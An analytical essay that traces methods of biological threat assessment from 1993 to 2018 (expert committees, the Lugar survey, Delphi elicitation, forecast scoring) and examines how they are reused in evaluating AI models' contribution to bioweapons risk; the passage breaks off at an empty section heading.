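# Methods of biotechnology threat assessment, 1993 to 2018, and their reuse in evaluating AI's biological risks

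## What these assessments are and how reuse can be shown

A biotechnology threat assessment is a judgment of how likely and how harmful a deliberate biological attack is, given what people can do with biotechnology and what they want to do. Such attacks are too rare for anyone to estimate a rate from past cases, so governments have asked specialists for structured judgments instead. Between 1993 and 2018, US agencies, the technology advisers of the US Congress and the national scientific academies produced a series of these assessments, using expert committees, rating tables, probability models, case histories and scenarios. Since about 2023, AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers have worked on the closely related problem of whether an AI system would make a biological attack easier. Some of their methods look much like the older ones, but only evidence about each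 case can show whether they took over those methods and their known faults.

### Threat, vulnerability, consequence and risk

Analysts who assess a threat want to know who could attack, who would want to, whether the attack would succeed and how much harm it would do. Everyday speech runs these questions together under the words "threat" and "risk". Official usage keeps them apart. In the risk lexicon of the US Department of Homeland Security, DHS (2010) describes a threat as any person, group, event or action with the potential to do harm. For calculation, the department measures the threat of a deliberate attack as the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, which depends on the adversary's intent and capability. Vulnerability is a feature that leaves a target open to harm, and its usual numerical measure is the likelihood that an attack succeeds once someone has attempted it. Consequence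 is the effect, in deaths, illness, money or disruption. Risk is the potential for an unwanted outcome, and it depends on both likelihood and consequence. In the simplest numerical form:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × harm if the attack succeeds

In the lexicon's hypothetical example of a guarded site, the chance of an attempted attack is 5 percent, guards fail to stop an attempt 10 percent of the time, and security equipment then fails 30 percent of the time. The vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent, and the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15 percent. If attempts become twice as common, the chance of a successful attack doubles even though the defences have not changed.

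On these definitions, a threat assessment would strictly cover only who might attack, but people also apply the term to studies from 1993 to 2018 that cover success and harm. Capability also affects more than one part of the formula. People who gain a skill are more likely to succeed, and some of them may try only because they could now succeed. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, allows for both effects. In his scenario, AI help raises the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work and doubles the share of those capable graduates who would try.

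DHS distinguishes probabilities based on long-run frequency from those that express a degree of belief, and concedes that precise estimates of the first kind are generally not possible for a catastrophic terrorist attack. Assessments therefore rely on degrees of belief, and most of the methods are ways of organising opinion. The most formal is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ratings from specialists.

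Inconsistent vocabulary has also caused confusion. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Homeland Security's first bioterrorism model and found it necessary to append a dictionary, the National Academies' *Appendix A Lexicon*. The committee noted that intelligence analysts call gathering information "analysis" and the resulting description of the situation an "assessment", while risk specialists use the two words the other way round. It also objected to the department's use of "relative risk". In medicine the term compares harm among people exposed to something with harm among people who were not, but in the department's model it meant one biological agent's share of total expected harm. A trial that compares people who have an AI system with people who don't produces a ratio of the medical kind, so someone who reads both bioterrorism risk assessments and AI trials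 can easily misread a figure.

Keeping the terms apart also makes omissions easier to see. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) complains that bioterrorism assessments had historically focused on vulnerability, consequence and technology, with little attention to what real adversaries intended or could do. It calls this understandable because intelligence on the subject was scarce. Such assessments mainly addressed the second and third factors in the formula, with little on the first.

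### The main assessments, 1993 to 2018

The series begins with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* explains that the agency took on studies at the request of committee chairs and that a full assessment usually took one to two years. Two Senate committees requested the study that became OTA's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), and three other committees across the House and Senate endorsed the request. A companion volume, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), covered the technical requirements of such weapons, the signs that might reveal their production, and the hurdles that might provide opportunities to control their spread. OTA staff wrote both volumes. An outside panel gave criticism but did not have to endorse the result, and OTA alone was responsible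 for it.

At the National Academies, the committee that writes a report is responsible for it. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) came from a committee asked to review the rules and institutions that govern research. According to the National Academies summary, the committee was concerned that someone would steal or divert dangerous agents from a laboratory, and that published results or techniques would help someone create new ones. It proposed that seven kinds of experiment should need approval from the biosafety committees that already existed at about 400 US institutions. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) covered the next five to ten years. According to the National Academies, its sponsors included the Department of Homeland Security, the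 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration.

Homeland Security's own assessment, by contrast, began with a presidential directive. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) recounts that the directive, issued in April 2004, required the department to assess biological threats every two years, and that the department gave the first round to a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute. The last two entries in the table concern gain-of-function research (experiments that give a microbe new or stronger properties) and synthetic biology (the deliberate design and construction of biological systems).

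| Year | Who produced it, and for whom | Question | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Office of Technology Assessment, for committees of Congress | What would the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mean, and how could states control it? | Staff study with an outside panel and reviewers |
| 2004 | National Research Council | How should institutions oversee research that others could misuse? | Expert committee |
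| 2006 | Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, for several federal agencies | Which trends in the life sciences could bear on biological weapons in the next 5 to 10 years? | Expert committee |
| 2006 | Battelle, for the Department of Homeland Security | Which of 28 biological agents carry the most risk in terrorist hands? | Event tree with probabilities from experts |
| 2016 | Gryphon Scientific, for the National Institutes of Health | What are the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research? | Quantitative risk and benefit analysis |
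| 2018 | National Academies, for the Department of Defense | Which capabilities in synthetic biology deserve most concern? | Expert committee with a rating grid |

The rows differ in what was assessed. The 1993 volumes deal mainly with countries. The 2004 committee sorted experiments, and Battelle's modellers ranked disease agents. The 2018 committee rated capabilities rather than particular technologies. Denton, in *NASEM Report*, an account of the public briefing at the release of the committee's report, considers this choice perhaps the report's most influential feature. People who study AI usually want to know instead how much one tool changes what a person can do. A method built to rank agents or capabilities by concern does not measure this unless somebody adapts it.

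### What AI-bio evaluation is

An AI-bio evaluation is any test or study of whether an AI system makes biological misuse easier or more harmful. AI developers run many of these evaluations on their own models, often before release, and several publicly committed to doing so at the White House in 2023. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, and research groups such as GovAI and the policy institute RAND design studies and interpret results.

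A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to repeat on each new model, and evaluators often compare the model's score with that of human specialists. Righetti, for example, reproduces a comparison of AI systems with experts on eight biology benchmarks. The score measures how the system performs without a human user.

In a red-team exercise, people act as an adversary so that others can judge what an adversary could do. When the exercise evaluates AI, some teams usually have access to a model and others have only the internet, and a panel then scores their written plans.

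An uplift trial tests people to measure uplift, which is how much more they achieve with an AI system than with other tools, usually the internet. In the strictest trials, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system, so that a difference in results is unlikely to reflect a difference in who took part.

A risk model combines such findings with estimates of what the tests leave out. Righetti explains the need for one with a hypothetical trial in which an AI system enables an additional 10 percent of science graduates to complete a demanding piece of virology. The trial result alone is not enough to estimate how much more likely a major epidemic becomes, because that also depends on how many graduates want to cause one, how many of those the authorities would stop, and what would happen after a release. Writing in 2025, he found only limited attempts to convert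 such results into estimates of risk. His own model uses six parameters and relies on case histories, interviews and forecasts, as earlier threat assessors did.

The first three forms of evaluation inform the formula's middle term, the chance of success, but provide very little information about intent. Even with a strong benchmark score and a large uplift, the risk can be low if almost nobody wants to attack, and a small uplift could matter a great deal if many people do. The older assessors faced the same gap, which is one reason to look at how they filled it.

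### Documented reuse and resemblance

The claim that AI evaluators "inherited" a method is a historical one and needs proof. Reuse counts as documented if a later study cites the earlier one, or if the same people or the same contractor worked on both. Without such a link, a resemblance may mean only that two groups faced the same problem. For example, anyone estimating the probability of a chain of successive events would multiply the probabilities of the steps, even without knowing Homeland Security's work.

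The older assessments supply clear examples of documented reuse among themselves. The 2006 academy committee wrote that its recommendations "build on and reinforce" those of earlier reports, and named the 2004 report. Denton traces the 2018 rating framework to the same 2004 report and to a 2012 work by Jonathan B. Tucker, who had been on the project staff at the Office of Technology Assessment in 1993. The citation documents the reuse of Tucker's 2012 work. His earlier job shows how ideas from 1993 could have reached the 2018 committee, but not which ideas, if any, did. Shared staff and contractors are generally weaker evidence of reuse than a citation, because they establish only that the knowledge was available.

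In 1993 the congressional analysts looked for technical hurdles where a weapons programme might stall, to find places to apply controls. In 2025 Righetti looked for "hard steps" that AI might make easier, to find AI abilities to watch for. The similarity is striking, but it does not by itself show that the later work drew on the earlier, because almost any study of either subject would probably ask where people fail.

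Righetti's report also contains an example of the stronger evidence, which needs careful interpretation. He cites the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) as a precedent for numerical risk assessment in counter-terrorism, and cites it again among the works that dispute whether such assessment suits terrorism at all. The 2008 report is mostly a criticism. According to Parnell and colleagues, its committee found unnecessary complexity throughout the department's model and an illusion of precision in the results. Righetti takes advice from the literature that includes this review to keep models simple, add qualitative discussion and draw on a representative range of experts. The citation therefore documents reuse of a general approach, together with an attempt to avoid a fault that others had found in it.

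He uses the 2018 academy report differently. He cites it for the idea that technical work proceeds in repeated cycles of design, construction and testing, and for its account of the laboratory skills involved. This is documented reuse of a concept and some findings, but not of the rating grid for which the report is best known. He also cites Gryphon Scientific's gain-of-function analysis, both as an example of quantitative method and as evidence that experts disagree.

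Righetti thanks Rocco Casagrande, a founder of Gryphon Scientific, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* is a standard source for the view that weapons programmes have been held back by the need for tacit knowledge, the skill that written instructions do not fully convey. He also cites the book on one side of a disagreement about how difficult the work is. So he heard from both the older field and its critics. It is harder to tell how much either changed his estimates, and he cautions that review and advice do not imply endorsement of the report or its findings.

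## Expert committees that reach a judgment by consensus

Three of the six assessments in the table above came from committees of the US National Academies. Such a committee studies a question for a sponsor, usually a federal agency, and publishes one report that all its members have accepted. Readers can see the report and its references, but not the discussion that produced it.

### From the charge to the published report

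A study begins with a written statement of task that defines the question. According to the National Academies, sponsors have no control over a study once this statement and the budget are final. Sponsors therefore influence a study mostly through the wording of the question. The Academies then choose the committee members, who serve without pay.

Next the members gather evidence from outsiders' submissions, the scientific literature and their own investigations, according to the Academies' guide to this stage, which the US Environmental Protection Agency reprinted (EPA, 2016). They also try to hear from people with direct knowledge of the problem. With few exceptions, these evidence-gathering meetings are open to the public, and anyone can inspect the written material that outsiders submit.

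Committee members draft their findings in private. The National Academy of Engineering, one of the three academies, explains that closed meetings keep the drafts free from outside influence. The public receives a short summary that names the members present, but all analyses and drafts stay confidential.

Once every committee member is satisfied with the draft, it goes to outside experts for review. Under the National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products*, these reviewers comment in writing, the members revise the text, and one or two other experts judge the revision. The committee does not know who the reviewers are. According to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the reviewers check, among other things, whether the report answers the whole statement of task without going beyond it. The sponsor cannot receive the report until the review is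 over, and the review documents remain confidential even after the report is released.

The National Academies follow the same procedure even for subjects where nobody is trying to cause harm, and none of its steps deals specifically with an adversary. A standard notice in *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) defines a consensus report as the committee's evidence-based agreement on its task and as the position of the Academies.

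### Seven classes of experiment, 2004

The National Academies committee for *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* was asked to review the existing rules, decide whether they could prevent destructive uses, and recommend changes that would still let legitimate research go ahead. It was not asked how likely an attack was. The committee added one subject of its own, the control of published information. The report explains that the members thought this subject was implicit in their task, and that the White House had just announced a renewed interest in restricting "sensitive but unclassified" research.

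The National Academies' *Biographical Sketches of Committee Members* gives the backgrounds of the committee's 18 members. Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the chair, and people in the field still call its report the Fink report. He and nine others were laboratory or medical scientists at universities, a cancer hospital and a drug company. The rest included a specialist in laboratory safety, a bioethicist, a former general counsel of the Central Intelligence Agency, and a lawyer who worked on weapons treaties. Two members had inspected Iraqi sites for the United Nations, and one of them, David Franz, had also commanded the US Army's infectious disease institute.

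The committee drew on the open literature, material from experts, and advice from White House staff and from specialists inside and outside government. It also examined three published experiments that had caused public alarm: a pest-control study that unexpectedly made an animal virus more lethal, the laboratory synthesis of a known virus, and a comparison of how two related viruses resist the immune system. The members considered whether the techniques were already in print, what an attacker would gain, and whether publication helped defenders. News coverage had treated the synthesis as a recipe for terrorists, and a member of Congress had introduced a resolution criticising its publication. The committee replied that scientists had known the underlying principle since 1981 and that the work gave a terrorist no technical advantage. It thought publishing the pest-control study had been right,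 partly because defenders could now prepare for the effect.

The National Academies committee concluded from these cases that such judgments are qualitative and that experts have to make them case by case. Expertise in one field may not be enough to see what a result means in another. This was a main reason the committee favored relying on scientists to govern themselves over defining acceptable research by regulation.

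The committee named seven classes of experiments to examine: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape diagnosis or detection, or enable the use of an agent or toxin as a weapon.

Ronald Atlas, a microbiologist on the committee, explained where the list came from in June 2005, at the first meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a body the committee had proposed. According to the transcript, NSABB's *Inaugural Meeting* (2005), the members started in part from the National Institutes of Health's guidelines for recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. The original guidelines warned against using the technique to make microbes resistant to useful drugs. The committee extended the concern to vaccines and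 then added the other five classes. This is documented reuse, although the evidence is a member's recollection. The 2004 report also cites an earlier list, by Kathryn Nixdorff and Wolfgang Bender, of four kinds of microbial manipulation. At least three of the four resemble classes on the committee's list, but Atlas did not mention the earlier list.

Atlas called it a conscious decision to classify experiments by what they do rather than by the organism they use. US law already listed dangerous organisms, but a list of experiments can also cover work on a microbe that nobody has thought to add to the legal list.

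The report gives several reasons for choosing these seven classes. All were feasible with existing knowledge or with advances the committee expected soon. Some resembled natural changes that had led to pandemics, and others had been part of past weapons programmes. Some could lead to great damage without adding much to medicine or defence. The members confined the list to microbes and their products because they considered these the most imminent danger. They tried to avoid improbable scenarios and thought it unwise to project too far ahead in such a fast-changing field.

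The proposal described by the National Academies called for listed experiments to be reviewed, not banned. Researchers would mark on a form whether their project fell into one of the seven classes. A local biosafety committee would weigh benefit against danger and refer difficult cases to a national committee. The national committee would also have to write detailed guidelines for the classes, since the list did not define, for instance, how large an increase in harm or spread should count.

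### The 2025 committee on AI and biology

The National Academies returned to the subject after a 2023 presidential order called for a study of AI and biosecurity. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) was the result, funded by the Department of Defense and the National Academy of Sciences. The committee was asked to examine AI-enabled biological tools, which are models trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences, including how they could be misused to design transmissible agents and how they could be used for defence.

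General-purpose chatbots, the subject of most of the AI-bio evaluations described in the previous section, were outside the committee's scope. The committee included language models trained on biological data and considered how chatbots might one day help people operate other biological software, but it did not assess what chatbots can teach or explain to a user. Its findings therefore do not show that chatbots are harmless.

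The committee members reviewed literature and heard from experts, including at three public meetings between August and October 2024. They used no classified information and stated that their report was not a threat assessment. They focused on what AI tools uniquely enable, which they called capability uplift (∆AI). Here the term refers to what the tools add to biological design, which the committee inferred from research on the tools rather than from an uplift trial.

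The committee looked for uplift across the engineering cycle of design, construction and testing. It found the most in forming ideas and in design, and some in analysing results. It then considered three possible misuses of increasing complexity. Existing tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though any harm would probably stay local. For changes to existing pathogens, the tools might predict some specific features linked to severity, but data were scarce and the biology was hard to model. No available tool could design a complete new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. It judged that this ability would be the most significant of the three if it ever arrived.

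The committee judged that the tools did not necessarily make physical production easier and that production remained a significant bottleneck. More capable automated laboratories could change that. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a staff briefing for Congress covering events up to September 2026, likewise notes that someone must physically make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has practical use. The briefing is not an expert panel's judgment, so it adds little independent support to the committee's finding. The findings about particular tools describe the models of early 2025 and need checking against newer ones.

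The committee anticipated this problem and recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies watch for certain developments and reassess the risk when one occurs. The main warning sign is new data. For example, if researchers assemble a dataset that clearly links viral sequences to severity of disease, evaluators should test whether AI models have gained the corresponding ability. The strategy depends on agencies noticing useful data before the dangerous ability appears. They could miss an ability that arose from a private dataset or from a better way of using old data.

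The 2025 report openly reuses the framework that an earlier National Academies committee published in 2018 for synthetic biology. The framework has four factors: how usable a technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the people involved would need, and how well others could limit the damage. The reuse is only partial because, according to the National Academies summary, the 2025 committee supplied a technical assessment for use with the framework and left a full consideration of the risk to others. The 2018 framework itself drew on the 2004 Fink report, which therefore also indirectly influenced the AI study.

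### What the method does well and badly

A mixed committee can correct mistakes that a single profession would miss. The members who examined the alarming experiments knew the earlier virology, unlike most journalists and legislators. The 2025 committee distinguished designing a molecule from designing a working virus, a distinction that a general warning about AI and biology could easily blur. Outside review then lets other specialists find factual errors and claims that go beyond the evidence. These specialists can tell whether the committee has described an experiment correctly, but they have much less evidence for judging whether a hostile group would ever use it.

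Consensus also hides how much the members disagreed and how confident they were. Atlas told the NSABB that during the deliberations some people had insisted there was nothing to look for, while others "brought doom and gloom", particularly about the new knowledge of genomes. He did not say which of them were members and which were visitors. The committee regarded the gloomier warnings as alarmist at that point and restricted the list to microbes. The report gives no vote or range of estimates, and the drafts are confidential, so a reader of the seven classes cannot tell whether that decision was close. Private discussion may help members change their minds without embarrassment, but it also hides whether everyone believed an agreed sentence or several people merely tolerated it.

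Committee members' comments after publication don't always show what they argued about. For example, one member of the 2025 committee wrote in The Connected Ideas Project that the truth was neither as dire nor as utopian as people claimed, which fits the published report but gives little idea of the disagreements behind it.

Another weakness is the lack of access to secret intelligence. Without it, the 2025 committee could judge what AI tools could do but had little basis for saying who might be trying to misuse them, so it declined to call its work a threat assessment. Secret intelligence does not necessarily make a committee right, however. The Fink report cites the US intelligence estimate of October 2002, which judged that Iraq had biological weapons, and the interim search report a year later, which revealed no stockpiles. When a committee relies on open evidence, outsiders can at least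 check its judgment for mistakes.

The Fink committee's judgments about terrorists were less well supported than its judgments about experiments. It stated that the capacity for harmful biological research was widely accessible to terrorist groups as well as to nations. Its supporting figures describe legitimate science, such as the more than 10,000 life-science journals and the growing research budgets of several countries. They show that knowledge had spread, but not that a small hostile group could use it. The members' biographies list experts in the law of terrorism, but none mentions research on how terrorists choose or carry out a plan. Even direct experience has limits. Franz told the NSABB that when he met a scientist at an Iraqi vaccine plant, he could not tell whether she worked on weapons. He expected intent to matter more as technical barriers fell.

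The scientists on the committee also had a stake in the answer. *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the anthrax letters of 2001, which officials attributed to a US-based microbiologist, cast doubt on the trustworthiness of scientists in general. A panel made up mostly of scientists then recommended that science largely govern itself, and Atlas described the proposal as a way to protect the life sciences. The scientists' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for self-governance than it would be for a claim about virology. The recommendation may still be right, because reviewers need scientific training to judge an experiment.

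The Academies' procedure ends when the report is published, with no later step to compare the findings with events. In 2005, less than two years after the Fink committee had finished, a vulnerability study was in the news that had involved no experiment, only working out on paper where harm might come. Atlas conceded that the committee had not anticipated such work, because it had pictured people in laboratories. He had expected the committee's list of seven classes to change, and the committee had asked for a standing board to update it. But updating the list would not test it against events. The list included no estimate of how often misuse would occur, so years without an attack would neither confirm nor refute it. The 2025 committee's "if-then" conditions are easier to check, at least for whether the expected warning signs appear before the abilities.

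Committees can be defended on the grounds that nothing better was available. At the 2005 meeting Arturo Casadevall, a member of the NSABB, presented a simple formula for scoring the weapon potential of microbes. He reported that the basic data were missing for most microbes already known to cause disease, and he concluded that where to draw the line was a political decision. A numerical score would have looked more exact than a committee's list without resting on firmer evidence. Twenty years later the National Academies still wrote that there could be "no unassailably objective formula" for deciding where to put resources.

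The other part of the defence is that a committee publishes its reasons. The Fink report does this well for its three experiments. A virologist who believes that one of them did give attackers something new can look up the earlier papers the committee cites and argue the point. The statement that terrorist groups could readily do such work is harder to contest, because the committee cites no comparable record of what such groups had tried and where they had failed.

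## Experts' numerical forecasts and how they have turned out

When experts each give a probability instead of agreeing on a committee's text, readers can see the average and the spread. They can also check whether the event happened when the forecast period ends. Several groups have collected such forecasts on biological attacks since 2005, and researchers now collect them on AI.

### How organisers collect probabilities

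In the simplest form of expert elicitation, an organiser sends every specialist the same questions and compiles the answers. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) advise organisers to define ambiguous terms, test the questions on a cooperative expert first, ask for a range around each number, and record how the expert arrived at it. Their review, published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, also lists common biases. Experts give too much weight to events that come easily to mind, stick to a first impression, and underestimate their own uncertainty. Some give the answer they think the organiser wants.

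The Delphi method adds feedback. Experts first answer separately, then a facilitator shows everyone the group's answers, usually without names and often with reasons, and each expert may revise. The facilitator can repeat this for several rounds. Anonymity spares junior specialists from having to contradict famous ones in public, and experts may learn of evidence they had missed. But they may also move towards the middle only because others are there, so closer agreement in the last round does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

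Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, applied the Delphi method to biological weapons while the US government was waiting for its analysis of gain-of-function research. They argued that analysing the security risks of research first requires determining how likely biological weapons are to threaten national security and how great the risk is that legitimate research will be misused, but conceded that such an assessment is "fraught with uncertainty". A Delphi study can show which disagreements remain after experts exchange views, but it can't establish which experts are right.

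AI researchers have also used the Delphi method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a Delphi study with human experts and a simulated one in which language models play the experts. Participants estimate how much an AI system would change the probabilities in a risk scenario. They start from the difficulty of the tasks the system can solve, and the researchers encourage them to infer what else such a system could do. Reusing this general forecasting procedure does not establish a link to any earlier survey on biological weapons. In the simulated version, language models trained on much the same text may share the same errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience.

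### The Lugar survey of 2005

The best-known survey came from Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who wanted to draw more attention to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that he sent out 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005 and got 85 back. The respondents had experience in diplomacy, military affairs, arms inspection and intelligence, among other fields. Lugar did not survey officials then serving in the administration. He published the respondents' names but did not attribute individual answers. There was only one round, so nobody revised an answer after seeing other people's.

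Two of the 21 questions asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities", one over the next five years and the other over the next ten. The median answers were 10% for five years and 20% for ten. The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because a minority gave very high figures. The averages don't show how widely the experts disagreed. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question, three put the probability below 4% and four put it at 97% or more.

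To find the source of this variation, Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 individual answers from the published charts, covering four kinds of weapon and both periods. The kind of weapon and the length of the period together explained only 8% of the variation. The other 92% presumably came from differences among the experts, which nobody can now investigate because Lugar's staff did not publish individual answers or ask for reasons. Booker and colleagues also found suspiciously many answers between 50% and 59%. For a biological attack within ten years, about 14% of respondents chose that band and about 4% chose the next one up. Many of the 14% probably wrote 50%, possibly to mean "I don't know".

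Another problem was that respondents answered questions outside their expertise, although Lugar had allowed them to leave blanks. Almost everyone answered almost every question, and no one could have been a specialist in everything from nuclear smuggling to epidemics. The reviewers conclude that many of the answers reflect the views of non-experts.

Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll, but most people who used the numbers ignored him. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey between 2005 and mid-2023. Only 14 of them openly criticised its methods or results, and another 15 raised doubts but used the figures anyway. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific values, 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. Some documents also changed the question. For example, a 2005 paper by Pinker, which Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes in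 an online appendix to the review, gives 29.2% as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar had asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

One figure from the survey has reached the literature on AI. Lugar wrote that the combined risk of any attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten. He acknowledged that nobody could simply multiply the separate answers together, because the risks were not independent, but he did not explain how he got the totals. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them from any combination of the averages or medians. In his review of earlier work, Righetti reports that the surveyed experts estimated a 50% likelihood over five years, without mentioning that Lugar left the total unexplained. He does not use the number in his own model, and he warns that experts have reached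 vastly different conclusions even with similar models.

### What happened afterwards

According to Booker and colleagues, none of the attacks in Lugar's questions had occurred by the time they wrote. Both of the periods he asked about had long since ended, so his questions can in principle be scored. Scoring them is harder because Lugar never defined "major" or "numerous". People would have disagreed, for example, about whether an attack that killed eight people counted.

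The clearest test of the survey's forecasts is a question outside biology, in which Lugar asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The actual number is at most one, North Korea, which carried out its first nuclear test in 2006. The five-year forecast was nearly right, and the longer ones were increasingly too high. This is better evidence of a tendency to overestimate than the absence of attacks, because a count shows how far off a forecast was, which a yes-or-no outcome cannot. However, the question concerned decisions by governments, and the same people could have been better or worse at judging terrorists.

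A more famous warning followed in December 2008, when a commission created by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. Its members thought terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world community acted decisively and with great urgency. They expected a biological weapon to be easier for terrorists to obtain and use than a nuclear one. By the standard Booker and colleagues apply to Lugar's questions, terrorists did not use a weapon of mass destruction between the report's publication and the end of 2013.

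The commission's forecast gives a date, which makes it more useful than most official warnings. But it applied only if governments failed to act, so it is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that governments did act. "More likely than not" also covers everything from 51% to near certainty, and at 51%, five years without an attack would have been almost as likely as an attack.

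### Why quiet years are weak evidence

A year without an attack does not show that a forecast was wrong, because someone who gives an attack a 10% chance expects no attack nine times out of ten. People often make the mistake of counting such a year against anyone who warned of an attack. In 2009, four years after Lugar's survey, a writer at Arms Control Wonk, a blog about arms control, noted that the worst had not happened and reckoned that 2010 would have to be gruesome for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

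The calculation is simple if the risk is the same each year and the years are independent. If the annual probability of an attack is *p*, the chance of ten quiet years is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk at 0.1% and another at 1%:

- at 0.1% a year, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%
- at 1% a year, it is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%

Both experts would expect ten quiet years. The chance of a quiet decade under the lower estimate, divided by the chance under the higher one, is 99.0 / 90.4, or about 1.1. An observer who thought the two experts equally likely to be right beforehand should therefore now favour the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1, although the estimates differ by a factor of ten. It would take roughly 250 quiet years to reach odds of 10 to 1, whereas a single attack in the decade would favour the higher estimate by almost 10 to 1.

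The four respondents who put the ten-year risk of a biological attack at 97% or more gave at most a 3% chance to the outcome, a decade without an attack. The median respondent, who put the risk at 20%, gave that outcome an 80% chance. The decade therefore discredits the very high forecasts, but it is only weak evidence for preferring a forecast of 1% to the median.

Booker and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion. They call the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because the average five-year forecasts implied only about a 50% chance of three quiet five-year periods in a row. But an outcome with a 50% chance is no evidence of a bad forecast. The five-year forecasts also covered only 2005 to 2010, while the calculation applies them to fifteen years. Some of their printed results don't follow from the formula they describe. For a chemical attack, they give a 0.82 chance of a quiet decade,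 but the formula gives 0.74. Another of their calculations supports the more cautious reading. When they combined the nuclear forecasts with the quiet years that followed, as an illustration, the average five-year risk fell only from 16.4% to 12.8%.

A scoring rule does not solve the problem, because it rewards forecasters for putting a high probability on what happened. After a decade in which none of the forecast events happened, the best score goes to whoever gave the lowest probabilities. Someone who knew nothing and answered 0% to every question would beat a careful analyst who answered 2%. To tell good judgment from habitual optimism, a scorer needs many forecasts, including some about events that did happen.

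JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded more bluntly in its 2009 report *Rare Events* that nobody can validate a predictive model of rare events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model. Righetti cites the report alongside the National Research Council's 2008 review. JASON's conclusion seems right for the low probabilities that most experts now give, but too strict for forecasts near 100%, which a few years without the event can refute. It also doesn't rule out testing forecasts of more common events that bear on the rare one, such as the results of AI evaluations.

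### The 2025 survey on AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, had already run a tournament in 2022. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the tournament included 14 questions on biological risk, of which participants had to answer only three. One of the 14 was about the chance that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, a forecast that is very hard to score.

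The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, tied the risk to particular AI abilities. The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, which addresses one complaint about Lugar's respondents. The organisers also defined the event more precisely than Lugar had, as a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths.

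The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The organisers then asked for the risk under 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a specified ability. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a demanding virology task, but only 0.4% if AI companies and suppliers of synthetic genetic material also adopted safeguards. The generalists gave similar answers to the scenario questions.

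A conditional forecast of this kind shows what experts believe would follow from a test result, so decision-makers can act on it before any attack. But it does not make that belief easier to check. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that would favour the baseline over the higher figure by about 1.01 to 1, because the chance of no such epidemic was 99.7% at the baseline and 98.5% at the higher figure.

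The survey also asked when AI would reach each ability. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants had forecast.

The error's implications for the 1.5% estimate are less clear. The participants misjudged the speed of AI progress, which is a separate question from the link between AI and epidemics. But those who expected the ability in the 2030s may have estimated the risk with that decade's more capable and more widely used systems in mind. If so, their conditional estimate does not apply to the models that passed the test in 2025.

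### Forecasts made before a laboratory trial

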